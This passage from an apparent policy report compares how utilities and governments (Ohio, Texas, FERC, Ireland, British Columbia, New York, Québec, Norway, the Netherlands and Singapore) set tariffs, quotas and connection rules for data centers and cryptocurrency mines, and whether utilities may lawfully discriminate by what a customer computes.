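Chelan County's minimum for computing customers was higher, at 90% of the electricity they had reserved. But Chelan also limited each connection to 3 MW, so losing one customer could cost it far less than losing a 100 MW customer would cost a utility in Ohio.

New York requires high-density customers to pay for grid upgrades in advance. This is safer than a long contract because the utility already has the money if the customer goes bankrupt. Advance payment works best for equipment that serves one site. A high-voltage line across central Ohio would serve many customers, some of whom might not arrive for years, so it would be hard to charge the first customer for the whole line.

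AEP Ohio relies more on collateral. In the example above, minimum charges at full capacity are $14.85 million a year, or about $119 million over eight years. Collateral of half that amount would be about $59 million, before counting the ramp-up years. New York's deposit of two months' bills would cover only about $2.5 million of the same charges. But companies with strong credit ratings do not have to post collateral in Ohio, so if they leave, protection depends on whether they can still pay.

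A customer that leaves at the first opportunity has three years left on its contract and owes an exit fee of three years' payments, about $45 million. It saves nothing compared with staying and paying the minimum, so the contract is close to a 12-year commitment in practice.

Even a 12-year contract may be too short. A utility that recovers $60 million in equipment costs evenly over 30 years will still have $36 million to collect when the contract ends, and other customers would have to cover it unless someone else used the equipment.

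### Should the terms apply to factories too?

Ohio's regulators had to choose between two settlements. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a Meta subsidiary supported one that would have covered any new customer above 50 MW, whatever its business. The Ohio Blockchain Council, the state's cryptocurrency trade group, also signed it. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the other, which covered only data centers.

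| | Technology companies' settlement | Settlement the commission adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new load above 50 MW | Data centers with new load above 25 MW |
| Proof required from the utility | Evidence that the grid is short of capacity at that site | None for each site |
| Capacity in the first year | At least 30% of the contract | At least 50% |
| Contract after ramp-up | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
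| Highest minimum charge | 85%, 80% or 75% of the contract, falling with its length | 85% |
| Early exit | After 5 years with a one-year fee, or after 7 or 9 years with no fee | After 5 years with a three-year fee |
| Capacity a customer can pass on to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group signed the technology companies' settlement, even though the same terms would have applied to large factories. The group's members did not want utilities to single out an industry. In an appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court, the association asked, "Which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block?" (quoted in Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026).

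The commission answered that data centers pose a greater risk than other customers do, and "a different type of risk", according to an excerpt published by EPRI, the power industry's research institute. Grant County's commissioners had also used risk to define a rate class for miners, but their tests could apply to any industry. Ohio's tariff specifically names data centers but does not distinguish between kinds of computing, so a 100 MW mine and a 100 MW AI data center would face the same terms.

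Georgia's rule is closer to what the technology companies wanted. In January 2025, regulators allowed Georgia Power to set special terms for any new customer above 100 MW. The utility can require minimum payments and contracts of up to 15 years, and can charge for new power plants, transmission and equipment at the site, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. It must also give regulators each complete contract within 30 days of signing, so they can check whether it protects other customers.

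EPRI reports that the Virginia utility Dominion proposed a rate class for customers with at least 25 MW of demand and a 75% load factor. These customers would sign contracts of at least 14 years. The criteria would cover most large data centers without naming them, much as New York's density test covered miners. They could also cover factories that run day and night.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio reported in February 2026 that developers had requested 30,000 MW but applied for studies of only about 13,000 MW, at 36 sites, and then signed contracts for 5,642 MW, or 19% of the original request. The company concluded that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that supporters also credit the new rules with making forecasts more accurate.

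Ryan Ausberger, president of the manufacturers' association, dismissed the comparison. He said the utility had publicized the 30,000 MW figure but never used it to plan the grid, and had not reduced its actual forecast.

A presentation to the regional grid operator, PJM, by the utility's parent company, AEP (2025), supports part of his objection. By September 2025, Ohio's queue had grown to 38,000 MW, but AEP forecast only 11,100 MW from new data centers. It calculated this by multiplying the 13,000 MW for which developers had requested a study by the tariff's 85%. Compared with that forecast, the signed contracts cut expected demand by about half, not four-fifths. But the new tariff charged developers for a study, which had probably already discouraged some of them. New Project Media reports that AEP Ohio said it would now use the signed amount for transmission planning.

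An accurate forecast can save other customers money before anyone builds a data center. PJM pays power plants years in advance to be available, and it buys more of this capacity when it expects more demand. If the forecast includes data centers that never open, customers across the region still pay for the plants meant to serve them.

It is harder to tell how many of the abandoned projects were speculative. Some developers may have taken real projects to another utility after waiting more than two years for the moratorium to end. That would still help AEP Ohio's customers, but it would move the demand elsewhere rather than eliminate it.

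The stricter terms also cover less than a third of AEP Ohio's contracted data center load. The utility had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the terms took effect, and those customers keep the old terms unless they expand by more than 25 MW. Grant County gave its existing miners three years to adjust and then charged them the full price. Exempting existing contracts is fairer to companies that invested under the old rules, but it leaves other customers with more of the risk.

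### Do other customers pay less?

The dispute in Ohio was partly about whether a lower minimum would have been enough. A witness for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, calculated that 6,407 MW of new data center load with a 60% minimum, the old percentage, would bring in $2.1 billion in present value over eight years. He estimated that a new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years, so by his figures the revenue would more than cover the line.

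The result depends on how much the utility has to build. If it needed three such lines at the same price, they would cost $3.6 billion. The 60% minimum would then leave a gap of $1.5 billion. An 85% minimum would bring in about $3 billion and leave a gap of $600 million. Customers who used more than the minimum would help close the gap.

In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association raises a different objection, noting that AEP itself told investors that contractual minimums were helping to increase its revenue. The association's expert had testified that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs. Higher revenue does not prove that customers' costs will rise, because regulators can use money from data centers to reduce what everyone else pays. The technology companies' settlement would have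 credited both exit fees and minimum charges to customers' transmission costs. The adopted settlement explicitly requires the utility to propose a way to return exit fees and forfeited collateral, but has no matching provision for minimum charges.

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, often opposes AEP Ohio but took its side in this case. Its *Data Center Costs* argues that the settlement will help protect households and small businesses from the cost of new lines. The Data Center Coalition replied that AEP Ohio had never presented formal studies showing that the tariff would do this, according to News 5 Cleveland. The best evidence so far that the tariff works is the smaller queue. Regulators could test its main purpose only if a large customer left or fell far short of its contract, because they could then compare what the customer paid with what the utility had spent.

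Customers pay for electricity itself as well as grid charges. Ohio households that do not choose an electricity supplier pay a default price, which the utility sets through wholesale auctions. If a large data center also bought power at the default rate, its demand could raise that price. A 2026 order from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) aims to keep the cost of supplying data centers from affecting other customers on that rate. New York's Rider A had used the same approach for cryptocurrency miners.

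### Texas: the power to disconnect

In June 2025, Texas adopted Senate Bill 6 to help prevent blackouts during power shortages, which minimum payments do not do. The law applies to customers above 75 MW. According to Power Magazine, they must help pay for their connection, meet uniform standards and install equipment that allows remote disconnection in an emergency. The law also covers data centers that share a site with a power plant.

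Under a similar rule, Chelan County would cut power to miners and data centers first if a substation ran short. Texas needs such a rule more for AI than for mining, because high power prices alone are unlikely to make an AI data center shut down.

But disconnecting a data center could interrupt services that other businesses depend on, unless the operator has backup power or can move the work elsewhere. The law gives operators a reason to prepare for this, but regulators won't be able to judge how well it protects other electricity customers until after a serious shortage.

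### The federal proceeding

Large data centers can affect the grid across several states, and the Trump administration wanted national rules for connecting them. On October 23, 2025, the Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

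FERC did not write a national rule. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their existing terms or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover factories and other large customers as well as data centers. FERC asked the operators to address five problems:

- slow or inefficient studies of connection requests;
- costs that shift to other customers, and a lack of transparency about them;
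- data centers that share a site with a power plant;
- the lack of transmission services designed for large customers with flexible demand;
- the study of new power plants that would serve large loads nearby.

FERC's show cause orders did not themselves change any prices or terms (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted. But commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

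A data center connected directly to a power plant may avoid transmission charges while still relying on the grid for backup. FERC rejected one such arrangement, between Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner, Talen Energy, then changed the contract so that Amazon would take power through the grid and pay for transmission.

PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and other eastern states, had a more ambitious plan to let it cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC raised the concern about discrimination even though PJM had based its rule on size and new generation, not on what the computers did.

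The grid operators filed their latest proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM proposes to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators proposed rules on flexible demand, cost transparency and customers that bring their own generating capacity. A joint review could show whether a planned power plant would serve a planned data center without a new power line, which can be easy to miss when plants and loads are studied in separate queues.

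In March 2026, several of the largest AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment to pay for the new generation and grid upgrades that their data centers require. Utilities can collect only what their approved terms allow, so the pledge needs a tariff or contract to back it, as did the Plattsburgh miners' offer to pay the winter surcharge.

### Ireland: bring your own power

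Ireland's rules have gone further than any of the American ones described here in making data centers supply their own capacity. Data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, much of it around Dublin, where the grid was running short of capacity. In 2021, the national energy regulator told network companies that, when a data center applied for a connection, they should consider whether the local grid was constrained, whether the site could generate its own power and whether it could reduce demand on request. The grid operator then effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin.

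The regulator replaced this approach in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests, and make that generation or storage available to the electricity market. After a six-year transition period, it must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

Kazakhstan dealt with power shortages by letting miners buy grid power only when there was a surplus. Ireland requires data centers to add generating capacity, which suits AI better because the chips can keep running when grid power is scarce. The requirement should protect other customers from shortages, but on-site plants may burn gas, and a data center can meet an annual renewable target while using gas power on a windless evening. Like the PJM plan that FERC rejected, Ireland's policy ties grid access to new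 generation. Ireland has one national regulator for its electricity network, while American authority over large loads is split between FERC and the states.

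## Where have governments ranked computing by its purpose?

Some governments have decided who gets electricity based on what customers use it for, rather than how much they draw and when. British Columbia has the most complete system. It permanently banned large new cryptocurrency mines and made AI data centers compete for a fixed amount of power, while gas plants, mineral mines and factories can apply for as much as they need. New York first paused permits for power plants that served cryptocurrency miners, and later exempted data centers with certain purposes from a wider pause. Québec, Norway, the Netherlands and Singapore have also ranked uses in some way. Nearly all of these rules rank whole industries, and very few distinguish between uses of AI.

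### British Columbia's ban on new mines

In December 2022, British Columbia suspended new BC Hydro connections for cryptocurrency mining for 18 months. BC Hydro, a public utility that relies mainly on dams, serves about 95% of the province's population. Miners had submitted 21 proposals totaling 1,403 MW, according to The Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro suspends new crypto mining connections due to extreme electricity use*. That was more than the 1,100 MW capacity of Site C, the province's newest large dam. The suspension exempted 13 mines totaling 273 MW, of which seven already existed and six were close to connecting.

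British Columbia wanted to keep the power for electric vehicles, heat pumps and industries that were giving up fossil fuels. In 2024, when the provincial government sought authority over electricity service to miners, it also complained that they "create very few local jobs". By then, officials had invited more than 400 First Nations (Indigenous governments and communities) and other groups to comment on a permanent policy. The officials needed more time to write the policy, so they extended the pause to December 2025, according to the government's *Electrical Connections for Cryptocurrency Mining*.

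On October 20, 2025, the British Columbia cabinet made the temporary rule permanent by deleting the 18-month limit from the provincial government's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024). The regulation now lists four large projects that had reached an early stage of study as "proposed" instead of "paused," and BC Hydro may not take them any further.

The ban covers only mines that would connect at 60 kilovolts or more and mines on local lines that request at least 2.5 or 5 MW, depending on the line's voltage. A 2 MW mine can still apply for a local connection. Conifex, a forestry company that planned to host miners, challenged the original pause in court and lost.

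### Which industries come first

BC Hydro used to have to serve large customers in the order they applied, "without consideration of what the end use of the power" would be, according to the Government of British Columbia's *New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line* (2025). By October 2025, its queue held requests from industrial projects for almost 6,800 MW, more than six times the capacity of Site C. Energy Minister Adrian Dix said that serving customers in that order without a plan would be "just chaos", according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026).

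In November 2025, the legislature passed Bill 31, which lets the cabinet set terms of service for data centers and for plants that make hydrogen for export. Mineral mining, oil and gas, liquefied natural gas, forestry and manufacturing face no limit and pay the standard industrial rate. Data centers of 10 MW or more must compete for a limited supply and pay more for it.

In its *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, the Government of British Columbia argued mainly that data centers and export hydrogen bring limited social, economic and environmental benefits compared with electrifying the province's older industries (oil and gas, mining and LNG).

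British Columbia expects a new transmission line to its north coast to lead to about 9,700 permanent jobs, mostly at mines, ports and gas plants. The line will carry 2,200 MW, according to The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet. That is roughly 4.4 jobs per megawatt. Matt Schultz estimates 0.8 jobs per megawatt for a cryptocurrency mine that has converted to AI, while the 95 growing businesses that AEP Ohio used as a comparison supported about 25. A strict ranking by jobs would therefore put British Columbia's resource industries ahead of AI but well behind many ordinary employers.

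The 9,700 jobs also depend on projects that may never open. Jeremy Valeriote, a Green Party member of the legislature, pointed out that few of the companies the line would serve had committed to build. He called the line "another public subsidy for resource extraction".

The environmental argument depends on what each customer would do without grid power. Connecting an LNG plant to hydropower reduces its emissions if it would otherwise burn some of its own gas to run its compressors, whereas a new data center has no existing emissions to cut. The province expects the north coast line to avoid two to three million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This estimate covers the industrial sites, so it does not show whether producing more gas for export is good for the climate.

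Resource companies also get help with the cost of connecting. Since 1991, BC Hydro has required customers who want more than about 150 MW to pay for the extra generation and transmission they need, which protects other customers' bills. The government decided to relax the transmission requirement for industries on the new line because charges in the billions of dollars could make their projects unaffordable. It had already given Cedar LNG, a 214 MW project, 200 million Canadian dollars toward its connection. When The Narwhal asked how he would protect other customers, Premier David Eby replied that the province's rates had historically been very low and that everyone shares the cost of major investments. Ohio's regulators wrote their data center tariff to prevent such cost sharing.

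Valeriote also objected to how much Bill 31 left to the cabinet. He said the government was giving itself "unchecked authority" and feared that friends or lobbyists would influence ministers' decisions. The text of the bill partly supports his complaint. British Columbia's legislature let the cabinet write different rules for different facilities, people and places, and even define which activities count as mining cryptocurrency. In January 2026 the cabinet put BC Hydro in charge of choosing between data center projects and listed the factors the utility may consider, but a later cabinet could change that list without a new law.

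### The contest for 400 megawatts

The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) allows BC Hydro to give AI data centers up to 300 MW of new capacity in the two years from February 2026. Other data centers can get up to 100 MW. AI projects can have whatever part of that 100 MW is left unused, but other data centers have no claim on unused AI capacity. In 2028 the limits fall to 150 MW and 50 MW, but they cover one year instead of two, so the annual pace does not change. *Data centre regulation in British Columbia*, by the law firm BLG, nevertheless describes the limits as tightening.

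A site counts as an AI data center if at least 10% of its electricity goes to AI. A 100 MW building with 10 MW of AI servers would compete for the AI allocation, even if banks and shops used the other 90 MW for ordinary data storage. As more companies add AI to their software, fewer data centers will stay below 10%, and much of the 100 MW set aside for conventional sites could go to AI projects.

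No project can request more than 145 MW at one site, so two projects of the maximum size would take 290 of the 300 MW. These amounts are small by the standards of AI training. Neighboring Alberta set a temporary limit of 1,200 MW for large loads and gave 970 MW of it to a single project, according to BLG. The firm warns that developers who can't get grid power in British Columbia may have to generate their own, possibly with natural gas. The province's limit could then save hydropower for other customers while increasing emissions from data centers.

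The contest covers expansions of 10 MW or more and buildings that change their use, as well as new sites. According to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a company that bought an industrial site with a 50 MW connection and turned it into a data center would have to compete if the data center used 10 MW or more. The owner of a closed mill therefore can't sell its power supply to an AI company along with the land. The same rule appears to cover cryptocurrency mines that switch to AI, as many American mines have done without requesting new power.

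Developers could continue under the old process if, before February 1, 2026, they had signed an agreement for a detailed connection study or paid a design deposit for a local line. Everyone else in the queue had to enter the contest, and only the winners keep their place.

### What applicants have to offer

Applicants must first meet minimum conditions on price, finances and flexibility, including agreeing to pay at least 10% more than the standard rate. For a company paying $60 per MWh, that would add $6, or about 0.6% of the median AI cloud revenue per MWh in TheEnergyMag's September estimates.

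They must also cut their demand on 24 hours' notice without compensation. The minimum is 10% of the requested load for at least 144 hours a year, in blocks of at least four hours. For a 100 MW site:

100 MW × 0.10 × 144 hours = 1,440 MWh a year

At a 95% load factor, this is less than 0.2% of the site's annual consumption. An operator could probably meet the requirement by pausing some training, without interrupting its live services. Applicants can improve their chances by offering larger cuts or a higher price.

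Finally, applicants have to show that they or an affiliated company can pay, and post a letter of credit for 25,000 Canadian dollars per megawatt. A winner with a 100 MW project loses this 2.5 million dollars if it withdraws, or if BC Hydro has not started supplying it by the end of 2034. Like Ohio's study fees and collateral, the letter of credit discourages developers who only want to hold a place in the queue.

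BC Hydro then scores the remaining applications. BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026) gives these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro | 30% | Cost of service, revenue, demand the site can cut on request |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the company was formed, foreign control and access, share of the site for data under Canadian control |
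| Economic and community benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, reuse of old industrial land, location in a region where industry has declined |
| Benefits to First Nations | 10% | Ownership shares, jobs, contracts, letters of support |
| Environment | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, readiness to reuse heat |

Jobs were a main reason for limiting data centers, but they are only part of the economic criterion, which is worth 20%. Data sovereignty, which concerns keeping data out of foreign hands, is worth 30%. If a Canadian company earned 25 of those 30 points and an American one earned 5, the American company would trail by 20 points, as much as the entire economic criterion is worth. It could close that gap only with a far better offer on price, jobs or the environment.

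The regulation allows BC Hydro to consider only the factors it lists, and the purpose of an AI model is not one of them. A company that trained medical models would get no extra points for that over one that generated advertisements, unless its work also brought more jobs or kept more data under Canadian control. When asked about a non-profit that planned to archive data and run AI, BC Hydro confirmed that the non-profit would have to compete like any other applicant if it needed 10 MW or more.

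British Columbia thus judged value mainly when it chose which industries had to compete for electricity. Among AI projects, it mostly judges the owner, the location and the terms of the deal. These are easier to check than how useful a computation is, and they still let the province favor projects with more local benefit.

### Discretion and results

The criteria limit what BC Hydro may consider but leave it wide freedom in applying them. Its *Request for Applications* (2026) gives it "sole, absolute and unfettered discretion" with no duty to give reasons, unless a particular provision requires otherwise. Applicants also give up the right to claim lost profits. BC Hydro appointed an outside lawyer as a fairness monitor, who can see all the documents and hear applicants' concerns. This protects applicants less than a regulator with the power to overturn the result would.

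The timetable may also have favored companies that had already done much of the work. BC Hydro opened the contest on January 30, 2026, and closed applications on March 9. It refused requests for another 60 to 90 days, including one from applicants who wanted more time so that their community could benefit. The next contest is likely in early 2028.

BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* gives mid-September 2026 as the date for notifying applicants. The utility can choose whether to publish the winners' names, and it planned to keep individual bids private. It remains unclear who won. Winners are not guaranteed electricity, because they still have to go through the normal connection process, and BC Hydro can release less than 400 MW if its system can't supply that much.

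### New York: power plants that served miners

New York's legislature restricted mining through air pollution permits. Companies had begun to buy old fossil-fuel plants to power their mines, so local utilities could not control their electricity use by refusing a connection or charging a special rate. In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that paused new air permits for fossil-fuel plants supplying proof-of-work mines on site. During the two-year pause, the state also could not renew a permit if the renewal would let such a mine use more electricity.

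The law's restrictions depended on both the purpose of the computing and the fuel used to power it. A mine that bought power from the grid could continue, even if the grid burned gas to supply it. The law also did not cover a gas plant that powered an AI data center. The same plant could therefore become eligible or ineligible for a permit when its owner changed what the computers did, even though its emissions per MWh stayed the same.

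The pause was supposed to give state officials time to study mining's environmental effects. It expired in November 2024, but the state didn't release a draft of the study until May 2025. Lawmakers therefore had no official findings to use when deciding whether to extend or replace the pause.

The 2022 law did not cover Greenidge, the power plant at the center of the campaign for it. Greenidge, a former coal plant on Seneca Lake, had switched to natural gas and reopened in 2017 to sell power to the grid, and it later began using much of its output to mine bitcoin. Its owner applied to renew the air permit in 2021, and the law exempted applications that the state had already received.

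The state's Department of Environmental Conservation refused the renewal anyway, in June 2022, under a 2019 climate law that sets limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The department objected that emissions had risen and that the plant's main purpose had changed from supplying the grid to supplying its own mine. The purpose mattered because the law lets an agency approve a project that conflicts with the limits if the agency can justify doing so. Preventing blackouts might have justified an approval, but the department saw no comparable need for a plant that mined bitcoin.

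Greenidge kept operating while it appealed. The department confirmed its refusal in May 2024 and told the company to close the plant that September, but the company went to court. In November 2024, a state judge ruled that the department could refuse permits under the climate law but had not properly considered whether the plant's operation was justified. He annulled the decision and sent the case back to the department. A year later, the company and the department reached a settlement that would let the plant run and reduce its permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 40% by 2030.

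By then, the plant had operated for more than three years after the first refusal. The settlement also shifted the dispute from mining to a limit on emissions. That limit does not depend on what the computers do, so it would still apply if Greenidge replaced its mining machines with AI servers.

### New York's exemptions for data centers

In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 paused state permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. The order exempts some data centers based on their purpose, including those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing center that the state and several universities created for research.

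These exemptions come closer to ranking uses of AI than British Columbia's contest does. A 60 MW center for university research can proceed in New York, while an otherwise identical one that runs a commercial chatbot has to wait. In British Columbia both would have to compete, and the university would have no advantage unless it scored better on the listed criteria.

The word "mainly" also creates a different test from British Columbia's 10% rule. If it means more than half of a site's electricity, a 100 MW data center that used 51 MW for medical research could use the other 49 MW for anything. In British Columbia, 10 MW of AI would put the whole 100 MW site in the AI category. New York's test makes it easier for a project with a favored use to proceed, but gives developers a reason to add just enough of that use to qualify.

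Commercial data centers often serve many kinds of customers. A cloud company may rent the same servers to a hospital in the morning and an advertiser in the afternoon, and its mix of customers can change after the state has issued a permit. A drug company that trains AI models could reasonably describe its work as research, medicine or part of manufacturing. The exemptions are clearest for buildings that serve a single institution, but few hospitals or universities need 50 MW of computing. The order names Empire AI, so its case did not require this kind of interpretation.

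The state had an obvious interest in exempting its own project. The exemption could still be justified, because a public research center may well benefit more residents than a private site of the same size. But a government will find it hard to rank its own computing fairly against everyone else's. A published test that private or non-profit research centers could also meet would reduce this problem, and the exemption for research provides one.

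### Québec: a quota that few miners wanted

Friesen reported in *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (August 2026) that Ontario had joined three other Canadian provinces, Alberta, Québec and British Columbia, in setting its own rules on grid access, power costs and local approvals for large computing loads. Québec was the first of the four to create a quota for cryptocurrency mining.

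Miners rushed to Québec in early 2018 because of its cheap hydropower. The provincial utility, Hydro-Québec, stopped accepting new requests while the energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, considered what to do. In 2019, the regulator created a separate rate class for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains" and offered it 300 MW of new power. Existing mines already had 158 MW from Hydro-Québec and 210 MW from city utilities, which brought the total to 668 MW.

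Miners who wanted a share of the 300 MW had to compete for it, as AI companies later did in British Columbia. The criteria were direct jobs, wages and investment per megawatt, and the reuse of waste heat. Winners also had to accept power interruptions for up to 300 hours a year, mainly when cold weather raised demand for heating. A miner that used more than its allotment paid a penalty price of 15 Canadian cents per kWh.

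Few miners took up the offer. By late 2022, Hydro-Québec still had about 270 of the 300 MW left, and it asked the regulator to let it keep that power for other customers. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply after the first rush and again in 2022, so it is hard to know how much the conditions deterred miners. But as in Chelan County, miners ended up using far less power than they had requested.

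Québec then extended its scrutiny from miners to all large new customers. Under a law passed in 2023, a new project of 5 MW or more needs approval from the minister responsible for energy. The minister considers whether the grid can supply the project, along with its economic, social and environmental effects. An AI data center therefore competes with battery factories, steel plants and other industries for electricity.

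This approach avoids a fixed list of favored industries and can account for an unusually good data center or an unusually poor factory. It also gives one politician much more power. Applicants in British Columbia at least know the weight of each criterion before they apply.

### Norway and the Netherlands

Norway first treated miners differently through taxes. Large data centers there paid a reduced electricity tax, and in October 2022 the government proposed ending the reduction for those that mined cryptocurrency. Finance Minister Trygve Slagsvold Vedum argued that the power market had changed completely since the reduction began in 2016. Other data centers would keep the lower rate, so the tax rate would depend on what a data center's computers were used for.

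In June 2025, Norway's government went further and announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods. Digitalization Minister Karianne Tung argued that mining used a lot of power and brought few jobs or other benefits to local communities. The government wanted to leave more electricity for other industries and other kinds of data center. China's planning agency had made the same distinction between mining and other computing in 2021.

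The Netherlands instead listed uses that should get power sooner and left all others to wait. Thousands of businesses were waiting for a new or larger connection because the grid was full in much of the country. In April 2024, the energy regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, allowed grid operators to move certain customers ahead in the queue. Customers who relieve congestion came first, such as a battery operator that stores power when the lines are overloaded. Security and emergency services came next, including defense, police and acute medical care, followed by basic needs such as housing, drinking water and schools.

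The regulator gave priority only to customers that performed one of a small number of essential functions, and its list had no separate category for data centers. A commercial AI data center would therefore usually wait behind a new school, even if it had applied years earlier, and so would a bakery or a car factory. The regulator did not need to compare the value of AI with that of other commercial uses.

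The Dutch also rank projects that relieve the grid above those with social value. A battery gets priority over a hospital because it can free up capacity that the hospital then uses. An AI company could in principle get priority for the same reason if it reduced congestion in the area, for example by adding large batteries. Agreeing to use less power at busy times might offset only part of the congestion the company caused.

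### Singapore and Johor

Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, when it was short of land and clean power. Data centers were using about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and later that year invited companies to compete for at least 60 MW. Officials looked for efficient buildings, plans to use cleaner energy and a contribution to Singapore's position as an international business hub. They required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. This measure divides a site's total electricity by the amount that reaches the computers, so a site with 10 MW of computing could use at most 3 MW for cooling and everything else.

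In July 2023, Singapore's government awarded a total of about 80 MW of data center capacity to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It ranked projects by efficiency and national economic benefit and did not ask for a particular kind of computing, so a company could win with servers for video recommendations as easily as with servers for science.

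Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border. Its data center capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,000 MW in 2024, including sites still planned or under construction. That is more than ten times what Singapore awarded in its contest. The pause does not explain all of this growth, because Johor also had cheaper land and power, and global demand for AI grew quickly after 2022. But Johor was an unusually good substitute because it is close enough to serve users in Singapore with very little delay.

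The shift probably also weakened Singapore's climate policy. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, while Malaysia burns much more coal, so a data center that moved across the border could cause higher emissions even if it was just as efficient. Johor soon began selecting projects too. In 2024 the state set up a committee to review applications, and by November it had rejected almost 30% of them, partly to protect its water and power supplies.

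### What each government favored

In most of these places, elected politicians or regulators acting under a specific law made the decisions. British Columbia is an exception because its utility, BC Hydro, scores the projects itself, although the cabinet chose the criteria.

| Government | Uses it favored | Uses it restricted | Criterion | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Mineral mining, gas, forestry, manufacturing | Large cryptocurrency mines; data centers of 10 MW or more | Jobs, public revenue and emissions between industries; weighted scores between data centers | Cabinet ranked the industries; BC Hydro ranks the projects |
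| New York, 2022 | Any use except proof-of-work mining | Mines with fossil-fuel power on site | Type of computing and fuel | Legislature and governor |
| New York, 2026 | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care, Empire AI | Other data centers of 50 MW or more | Main purpose of the site | Governor |
| Québec, 2019 | Miners with more jobs, wages and investment per megawatt | Mining beyond the quota | Local economic benefit and heat reuse | Energy regulator |
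| Québec, from 2023 | Projects with the best overall effects | Any weaker project of 5 MW or more | Grid capacity and economic, social and environmental effects | Energy minister |
| Norway | Other industries and data centers | New mining sites, under a 2025 proposal | Power use compared with local benefit | National government |
| Netherlands | Congestion relief, security and emergency services, basic needs | None by name; other users wait longer | Help for the grid, then essential functions | Energy regulator |
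| Singapore | Efficient data centers with national economic benefits | Other new data centers | Efficiency, cleaner energy and economic contribution | Government agencies |

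## Can a utility lawfully refuse or charge a customer because of what it computes?

A utility can usually charge a customer more, or delay its connection, if the way that customer uses electricity raises costs for others. Its legal case is much weaker if its only reason is the purpose of the computing. Courts in British Columbia and Washington State left restrictions on cryptocurrency mining in place after officials tied them to demand and cost. Under that reasoning, a utility has no basis for favoring an AI data center over a mine that uses the same amount of power at the same times. A legislature can treat the two differently, or forbid others to do so.

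### The test for undue discrimination

Utility law in Canada and the United States generally prohibits undue discrimination, which means treating similarly situated customers differently without a reason the law accepts. The prohibition is limited to undue discrimination because all rate-setting discriminates between customers. For example, regulators approve different prices for households, shops and steel mills because these customers do not cost the same to supply.

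Suppose a cigarette factory and a vaccine factory each draw 100 MW around the clock from the same line. Under the ordinary test, they pay the same price, even if the utility disapproves of smoking. If the cigarette factory ran only on winter evenings, when power is scarce, the utility could charge it more, but a vaccine factory on the same schedule would owe the higher price too.

A utility can use what a customer does with electricity (its end use) to identify a group that needs its own terms, but it has to justify those terms by the group's effect on the power system.

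How much freedom officials have depends on who is deciding. A utility normally needs approval from its regulator, which has to follow the statute that created it. A cabinet may have wider powers if the legislature has granted them. The rule against undue discrimination usually comes from a statute, so the legislature can make exceptions to it, as long as they are constitutional.

### Conifex's two sites

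Conifex, a forestry company that also generates power, wanted to move into computing. In April 2022 it applied to BC Hydro to connect two sites at 150 MW each. It planned to mine cryptocurrency there first and do other kinds of computing later. Northern Beat's opinion piece *Conifex challenges BC policy swerve disallowing data farms* gives the company's account, which is that its goal was to sell computing power for uses such as AI and that BC Hydro had suggested both sites.

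In December 2022, the provincial cabinet ordered the British Columbia Utilities Commission to suspend for 18 months BC Hydro's duty to serve new cryptocurrency mines. BC Hydro then removed two proposed Conifex sites from its interconnection queue. The pause did not affect a smaller Conifex site that was due to start at 3 MW.

At a 95% load factor, the two sites would have consumed:

300 MW × 0.95 × 8,760 hours = about 2.5 million MWh a year

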